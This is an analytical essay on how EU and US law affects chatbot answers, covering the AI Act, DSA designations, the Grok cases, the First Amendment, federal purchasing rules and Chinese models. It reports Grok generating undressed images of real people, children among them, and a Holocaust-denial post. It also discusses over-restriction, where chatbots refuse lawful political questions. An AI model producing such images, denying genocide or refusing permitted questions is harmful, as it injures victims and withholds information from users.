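A separate voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, describes how developers can meet Articles 53 and 55. Its safety chapter covers chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories assess these risks before releasing a model and send the AI Office a report. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance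 in some other way.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the final text was published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were late. It also gave companies that already had generative systems on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks. It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

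| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbot disclosure and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
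| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those meant to influence elections | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives December 2026 as the date for the new bans. The bans were not in the Commission's original proposal. According to the Cuatrecasas summary, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the Parliament each added a version during the negotiations.

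The two bans cover systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rules if it offers a system for either purpose, or if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, "refusal training", safe prompt design, and filters on what users ask and what the system produces. These examples cover all four places where a company can change a chatbot's answer. Companies may choose which safeguards to use, provided that they match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

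EU law can therefore lead a company to train refusals into a model's weights, as Chinese rules do. If an image generator refuses to undress a classmate in a photograph, the refusal may be both safety tuning and a government-required restriction. It would count as censorship under Pan and Xu's causal definition, although it has nothing to do with political opinion.

### Checks before launch

Some European duties do apply before a product reaches the public, and people could mistake them for a system of approval.

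The AI Act classes as high-risk any system intended to influence an election or how people vote. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about an election is not high-risk merely because a voter might find an answer persuasive. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk election system will have to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and in most cases will carry out this assessment itself. The Act requires an outside assessor for some high-risk systems, and the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for testing those under its supervision before launch. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the stand-alone uses the Act lists, this currently concerns only biometric systems, such as face recognition.

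The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission that the model has reached the threshold. Signatories of the Code also submit a safety report, but they don't need the AI Office's permission to release the model. The DSA likewise requires very large services to assess the risks of important new features themselves before introducing them.

After launch, the AI Office can demand information about the systems it supervises, inspect offices, order companies to explain how those systems work, and impose fines. It supervises chatbots made by the same company as the underlying model and those built into very large platforms or search engines, including ChatGPT and Grok. National authorities supervise most others, such as a travel assistant that a Spanish company builds on an American model.

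### Illegal content and risks to elections

The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law. It contains no list of forbidden opinions. A statement can therefore be illegal in one country and lawful in another. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, for example, so a post that does so is illegal content there.

Some EU restrictions are openly political. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Council banned companies from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the EU or helping to distribute their content. The Commission told search engines that the ban covered their results. A chatbot that finds an RT article and links to it could plausibly fall under the ban. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a model that learned from RT's articles during training and repeats their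 claims without a link.

The DSA places further duties on very large online platforms and very large online search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, civic debate, public security, fundamental rights, public health and minors. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Independent auditors check the work, and the company must eventually publish a report. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

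The term "systemic risk" is broader in the DSA than in the AI Act, where it concerns the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the DSA it includes harmful effects on civic debate, which lawful speech can cause. For example, a false rumour about a candidate may be lawful, and the DSA does not specify what a service should do about it.

The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are more specific, recommending that services with generative AI base election information on reliable sources such as the electoral authorities, warn users about possible errors, and point them to authoritative sources. A chatbot could follow this advice by giving a voter the registration deadline and a link to the official page. It could also give only the link, a deflection like Kimi's reply to the petition requests. An auditor could not tell from the European reply alone whether the company was following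 the guidelines, avoiding mistakes for its own reasons, or both.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU wrote the DSA for services that carry other people's information, but chatbots generate their own answers. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public at their request. ChatGPT fits this definition poorly because a model produces its answers and usually only one person sees them. Under the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j), people must be able to use the service to query, at least in theory, the whole web. Early chatbots that answered only from their training did not offer this.

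ChatGPT came closer to the second definition when OpenAI added web search. *Searching for Answers*, a Verfassungsblog article (2026), argued that the Commission should classify services by what they do and treat those that synthesise answers as search engines. By then OpenAI had reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU. The figure later rose to 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold.

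On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the press release *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal points out.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and OpenAI did not contest the search-engine label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The platform label might have suited OpenAI better, because platform law usually protects companies from liability for what their users upload, as Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content.

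It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where a request to name the candidates should now fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. This would exclude the kind of conversation where a slanted answer could matter most.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the designation more broadly. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34 also requires a company to assess its service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. Their reading seems more workable, because ChatGPT automatically selects when to search the web. On the narrow reading, the same question about a candidate could be covered one day and not the next, depending on whether ChatGPT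 ran a search.

Even where the DSA clearly applies, its duties are designed for a different kind of product. A search engine shows a ranked list, so an auditor can see which newspaper comes first. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that a chatbot combines sources into one answer, which makes it much harder to see how much priority each source gets. The DSA also requires an option without recommendations based on a profile of the user. ChatGPT users can turn off its memory of earlier conversations, but if they mention their political views early in a chat, those views may still shape later answers in the same chat.

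### The Grok cases

Grok fits the DSA more easily than ChatGPT because it is part of X, Elon Musk's social network, which the Commission designated a very large online platform in 2023. Grok can reply to users in public posts that other people see. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been part of a social network, "as Grok is".

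In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced images of many of them undressed, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including before it introduces an important feature.

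The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published an analysis of X's three annual risk reports. None had assessed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, its reasoning could help decide whether OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's conversations.

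This investigation is separate from an earlier case against X, which did not concern Grok. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design that could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

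In November 2025 Grok wrote in a French-language post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later acknowledged the error. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to a criminal investigation of X that it had opened in July 2025. Prosecutors are investigating the post as denial of crimes against humanity, an offence under French law rather than the DSA. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning. By then the investigation also covered sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Neither the search nor the summons establishes that anyone committed a crime.

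French law generally requires intent for a serious offence. That requirement is hard to apply when a model produced the sentence and nobody at the company read it. China's Interim Measures avoid this difficulty by treating the provider as the producer of every answer.

European authorities opened both Grok cases after the answers or images had appeared, and both concern a company that allegedly restricted too little. The cases are good evidence that they will investigate a chatbot's output, but weak evidence about political censorship, because the material at issue is child abuse, sexual images made without consent, and the denial of a well-documented genocide. If xAI now trains Grok to refuse to deny the Holocaust, French law may be one reason, but concern for accuracy and the company's reputation would be enough to explain it.

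### Do systemic-risk duties encourage over-restriction?

Critics of the DSA worry that it will discourage lawful speech. A company can check whether Holocaust denial is illegal in France, but it can't look up what counts as a negative effect on civic debate, and it could face a very large fine if it guesses wrong. The safest course may be to make its chatbot avoid elections, migration or vaccines altogether, since the company can easily show a regulator that it has such a rule. The state would then have reduced political speech without asking anyone to remove a particular statement.

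The same problem of unequal penalties arises in China, but the penalties work differently there. The DSA penalises a company for failing to assess or reduce a risk across its service, not for each bad answer, so the expected penalty for one doubtful answer is small. If a bad answer harms the company no more than annoying a user by blocking a good one, the company minimises its losses by blocking only answers that are more likely than not to be bad. The incentive to block is stronger when a company sets a general policy, because a regulator may ask what it did about elections as a whole.

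Defenders of the DSA reply that EU law also protects speech. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information without interference by public authorities. Under Article 52, any limit on this freedom must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The DSA also lists harm to freedom of expression and media pluralism as a systemic risk. A company that tried to reduce risks to an election by making its chatbot refuse every question about it could therefore create a systemic risk to freedom of expression.

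The European Parliament and Council concede that the Omnibus's new bans interfere with freedom of expression, but justify them as proportionate because they are "closely tailored". The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and companies need only take reasonable measures. A measure against "negative effects on civic discourse" would be harder to justify in this way, because neither the harm nor the required response has clear limits.

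Companies can also go to court. X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the December 2025 decision, and the United States has applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission says it is ready to defend its decision. Under the Omnibus, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. But the courts can also uphold limits on speech. In July 2022, the General Court rejected a challenge to the broadcasting ban by RT's French branch, ruling that the ban was a proportionate limit on freedom of expression.

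The reply is weakest where a company restricts its chatbot voluntarily. A court can review a fine or an order, but if OpenAI quietly trained ChatGPT to avoid questions about a party's migration policy, there might be no official decision to challenge. The user would also have no obvious remedy under the DSA, because its rules on explanations and appeals cover removed posts, not unanswered questions.

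So far the public record on Grok points to under-enforcement. X left Grok out of three risk reports, and ten months after opening its investigation the Commission had still not reached a decision. Vergnolle asks what the DSA can achieve against more contested content if it can't deal with child abuse images. But X may be unusual, and a company more worried about regulators could behave quite differently.

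ChatGPT's designation should make the worry about over-restriction easier to test. Researchers could ask it the same election questions from inside and outside the EU, before and after the duties begin in January 2027. If refusals rose only inside the EU, that would suggest a restriction for European users, although a simultaneous change in OpenAI's own policy could produce the same pattern. OpenAI's risk reports might then show whether it adopted the restriction to comply with the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will also be able to request internal data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A request for the company's rules on election answers would plausibly qualify.

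## The United States: free speech limits, federal purchasing and state laws

As of December 2026, no US law requires a company to get a regulator's approval for a chatbot's political answers. Such a law would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech against Congress, federal agencies and the states. Instead, the federal government attaches conditions to the AI it buys, state attorneys general write letters and file lawsuits, and legislatures pass laws against particular harms such as sexual deepfakes.

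The First Amendment restricts only governments. OpenAI may train ChatGPT to refuse every question about an election, and users have no constitutional claim against the company. If an official forced OpenAI to do this, the order would probably be unconstitutional. American judges therefore sometimes have to decide whether a government caused a restriction. Researchers ask the same question about Chinese models, but judges can order both sides to hand over their emails.

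### Why a Chinese-style filing rule would probably fail

If Ohio copied the Chinese procedure, a company would have to test its chatbot on political questions, send the results to a state office and wait for a filing number before opening the service to the public.

The wait would make the law a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The Supreme Court has presumed such rules unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it overturned an order shutting down a newspaper. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it accepted that a state could license films, but only if the censor promptly went to court and proved that the film was unprotected. Ohio's procedure would put the burden of proof on the company and leave the decision with an official.

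A US law that copied Article 4 of China's Interim Measures would also discriminate by viewpoint. A ban on harming the country's image would let a chatbot praise the government's record but not condemn it, and US courts almost never uphold such a rule. They would probably also find a ban on undermining "social stability" too vague, since a company couldn't tell in advance which answers were illegal.

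Some speech has little or no constitutional protection, including defamation, fraud, true threats and child sexual abuse material. States can also require developers to disclose some information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. It doesn't cover political opinions, so the objections to the hypothetical Ohio law mostly don't apply to it.

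### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech under the First Amendment. If they are, the case against Ohio's law is simplest. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself by choosing which posts to show, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better political balance. If training a chatbot involves the same kind of choice, a state can't demand "balanced" answers either.

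Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion how far this reasoning extends. A company makes an expressive choice when it writes a rule to remove posts supporting a particular position, but it is less clear that any human being makes one when the company has a language model determine which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued its maker. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but declined to rule so early in the case that the chatbot's words were speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video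 games and social media but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt", which seems fair. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it, as Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment*. The ruling doesn't bind other judges or establish that chatbot output is unprotected.

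Lawyers who want First Amendment protection for chatbot output rely partly on the developer's choices. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI companies exercise editorial control when they select training data, set goals for a model's behaviour and design its guardrails. This argument works best for deliberate policies. A developer that trains its model to present both sides of the abortion debate makes a choice much like an editor's, but nobody at the company may have intended a particular odd answer about tax policy. The argument also implies that the more deliberately a company has shaped its chatbot's politics, the stronger its claim against a government that wants to change them.

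The other argument relies on the user's right to receive information, so no one has to decide whether a machine can speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read it had First Amendment claims of their own, even though the claims of the foreign governments that sent it were doubtful. Dobson Santiago reasons that a chatbot's user is in the same position as those readers.

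Without limits, this argument could defeat almost any regulation of a product that produces words, as well as the claims of Setzer's mother. Dobson Santiago therefore proposes that the First Amendment protect the ideas a chatbot communicates but not its functional design, such as a lack of age checks. He admits that this line is hardest to draw in the cases that matter most. For example, if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design defect is what the chatbot tells the teenager.

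Free-speech groups emphasise what could happen if chatbot output were unprotected. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, warns that government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. EFF, a digital-rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. These are good reasons to protect political answers, but they don't show that every output deserves the same protection. Judges could strike down such a ban without settling that question, because the ban would target an idea. The Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment even to flag burning when a state objected to the message. Ohio's filing rule would probably fail for the same reason, whatever courts decide about companion chatbots.

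Courts are also deciding who is liable when a chatbot causes harm. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host, as a public figure, could not show the degree of fault that the First Amendment requires. In July 2026 another judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a widow's allegation that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

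Liability can change a chatbot's answers without any official asking for a change. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom it had earlier accused of sexual harassment, citing an invented newspaper article. The error plausibly came from a filter meant to prevent defamation suits. An outsider who saw only the error could easily have suspected political censorship, since Turley is a prominent political commentator.

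### The "woke AI" order

The federal government influences chatbots' political answers most directly as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy.

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

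The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of a dogma and cites images that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The budget office's guidance of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the principle without the example.

The guidance requires every new request for bids or order for a language model to include contract terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts, at the latest before using an option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. Agencies are encouraged, but not required, to apply it to national security systems.

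Vendors must always supply four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, materials for users, and a channel for complaints about biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about

- training that affects factual accuracy
- system prompts, especially for questions with incomplete evidence or several interpretations
- the types of output that filters block
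- tests for bias, such as paired prompts on political topics
- training that took place outside the United States
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

The last question could provide evidence that no outside test can. If a company discloses that it trained its model to avoid a topic because Chinese rules required it, nobody has to infer the cause from the model's refusals. The question also covers changes made for the EU or California. But agencies don't have to ask it, the guidance doesn't require them to publish the replies, and a reseller may not know the answer.

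The guidance relies on contract terms and has no counterpart to China's banks of test questions or its pass rates. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract this way must also pay the cost of removing its model.

Agencies have begun to pass these rules on to their purchasing staff. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026), dated 8 May, instructs its purchasing staff to put the principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models. This instruction does not establish how the department's officials would judge a dispute over a model's answer.

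### Choosing a product or controlling its answers

Defenders of the order can reply that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. They can add that an agency speaks for itself when it answers the public through a chatbot, so the Social Security Administration, for example, need not buy one that campaigns for a party. The guidance doesn't dictate an answer to any political question, and a company that dislikes the terms can decline to bid and still sell its chatbot to everyone else. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, notes that the guidance doesn't bar agencies from buying any particular model and mainly requires information.

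But Crowell also calls it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer and its terms can affect how companies design their products. Whether the public receives different answers depends largely on whether companies make a separate version for the government. Adding a system prompt for federal users is cheap, but repeating post-training for them costs more, so a company might prefer to train one model that satisfies its biggest customer and sell it to everyone.

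The principles are also vague enough to encourage caution. If a user asks an agency's chatbot why Black applicants are refused home loans more often than white applicants, an answer that discusses the evidence for discrimination could satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official might still consider it ideological. The vendor risks losing the contract over that answer, but risks almost nothing if the chatbot refers the user to a government statistics page instead. A similar imbalance in penalties encourages over-restriction in China, although the penalty there is closure of the service rather than loss of a contract.

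In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money for fighting AIDS, because the condition affected what they said outside the funded programme. By this reasoning, the government may specify the answers of a chatbot it pays for, but it may not use the contract to control what the company's other chatbots tell the public.

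The "woke AI" order is therefore a state content control, but only on chatbots the government buys. Calling it censorship of the public's chatbots would be a stretch without evidence that a company had changed them to keep federal business. A shift in a public chatbot's answers after December 2025 would not be enough evidence, because companies such as OpenAI have also changed their refusal policies for their own reasons.

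### When the government punishes a supplier

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) raised the question of whether the government was declining to buy a product or punishing its maker. The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions in its terms on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

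Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these measures were illegal retaliation for speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own AI supplier, but finds that banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic, even on non-military work, went far beyond a purchasing decision. Lin inferred a retaliatory motive from the record. Private negotiations had stayed respectful for months, nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public, and the department's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

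On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain security law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's decision, and one judge dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The department can therefore exclude Claude from its own supply chain under that law, despite the earlier ruling against the broader measures.

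The case bears only indirectly on political answers, because Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin also left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. If they are not, the government has more freedom to demand their removal, as long as it isn't punishing the company for what it said about them.

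The same court record describes an earlier incident, in 2025, in which Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's mission. The episode suggests that a government customer can get different behaviour without changing the public's chatbot. It also shows that official pressure can reduce refusals as well as increase them.

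### Pressure from state officials

Officials can also try to influence a chatbot without a contract or a new law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which someone had asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Several had put Donald Trump last, while Microsoft's had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Bailey called the answers misleading, demanded internal records about how the companies shaped their chatbots' output, and suggested they might have broken consumer-protection law and could lose their legal immunity for other people's content.

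In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten legal penalties to suppress it. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups, and the Court allowed the case to proceed. Courts consider how the official worded the message, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences.

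Missouri's letters look fairly coercive on this test, because an attorney general can sue and Bailey mentioned legal consequences. Consumer law does allow a state to investigate false advertising. If a company promised a neutral chatbot and secretly trained it to disparage one party, that might be deceptive. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an unwelcome ranking is weak evidence of secret training.

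Missouri's letters could have had an effect even if no court would have enforced them. A company can avoid the dispute by training its chatbot to decline to rank politicians. A researcher who noticed this refusal a year later would struggle to tell whether it came from Missouri's pressure, the company's own wish to look neutral, or both. Internal company emails from July 2025 would be much better evidence than further questions to the chatbot.

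Pressure over child safety is much less suspect. In August 2025, after reports of chatbots engaging minors in romantic or sexual conversations, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harming children. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and to show lawmakers which alleged problems they might prohibit, whether or not Florida wins.

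### Companion chatbots, minors and intimate deepfakes

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship. The New York law requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. It also requires a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service.

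California's law requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. To offer a companion chatbot, a company must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

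These legal duties overlap with safety tuning, as they do in China and the EU. Even without a law, most developers would want a companion chatbot to stop a conversation about self-harm and give a crisis line number. But the American laws target a specific danger to the user and don't mention political opinions.

The First Amendment still limits laws that protect minors. In February 2026, a federal judge drew on *Moody* to block Virginia's daily time limits on minors' use of social media, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) reports that another judge had blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to warn minors about effects on their health, and that the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent while litigation continued.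 A notice that a chatbot is a machine should be easier to defend than Colorado's warnings, because it states an undisputed fact. The rules on what a chatbot may tell a user about self-harm are closer to regulating speech, and their validity could depend on the question that *Garcia* left open.

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act mainly covers publication, whereas the EU's new ban applies to systems that generate the images. The removal duty applies to services that host users' content, so it might not cover a private chatbot that produces a fake nude for one user.

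A ban on political deepfakes is much harder to justify constitutionally than a ban on sexual images of private people who never agreed to them, because satire and exaggeration about candidates are a traditional part of political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material on First Amendment grounds. The judge considered the law far too broad.

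The White House wants fewer state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws, including any that force models to alter truthful answers, and gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. States with burdensome laws could lose some broadband funding under the order.

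An executive order can't repeal a state law, which remains in force unless Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down or the state changes it. The December order exempted child-safety laws from the national legislation it proposed, so laws such as SB 243 are a less obvious target than Colorado's. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state requirement to alter truthful output would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. In July 2026, the Commission proposed a policy statement on models trained to distort factual answers for ideological ends, which fits this instruction.

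The order is in some tension with the administration's free-speech argument. If a state violates the First Amendment by making a model change its answers, a federal agency could also violate it by deciding which answers are ideologically distorted. The agency has a stronger case if a company has lied to customers about how it trained the model.

### Chinese models and federal contractors

Restrictions on Chinese models reflect both the government's role as a customer and its concern about China's influence on their answers. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, an earlier House committee report alleged that DeepSeek secretly manipulates its results to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. A federal evaluation has also tested DeepSeek for such answers.

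On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a broader report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry, begun in April, into how American companies acquire and use these models. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

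The chairs focus mostly on security and economic dependence. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models' capabilities, and warns that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model that is good at hacking.

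The argument about content is less prominent but fairly strong. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, and the product still carries the original training. The chairs conclude that a company adopting a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions. The political restrictions trained into R1 are an example. They matter more when a model answers customers' questions about Taiwan than when it counts warehouse stock.

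The committee report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for tracing where a model comes from, systematic evaluations of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. The report isn't law, so these limits aren't binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them.

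The ban on federal contract work would cover a gap in the "woke AI" guidance. Vought does not require agencies to apply the two principles to models they get under a free open-source licence, although they should check them before use. An agency could therefore download a Chinese open-weight model without the contract terms it would need for a paid American one. A bill of materials would also help agencies find out whether a product they buy contains a Chinese model under another name.

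Other measures stop short of a general ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described the same pattern in October, with purchasing bans, technical defences and support for domestic competitors.

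Limits on federal purchasing are easier to defend under the Constitution than a general ban would be. If the government tells a contractor not to use Qwen on a federal project, it is specifying the service it pays for. A rule against using Qwen for any customer would look more like the ban on dealings with Anthropic, although a genuine security risk in the model could justify a broader restriction than hostility toward its developer could.

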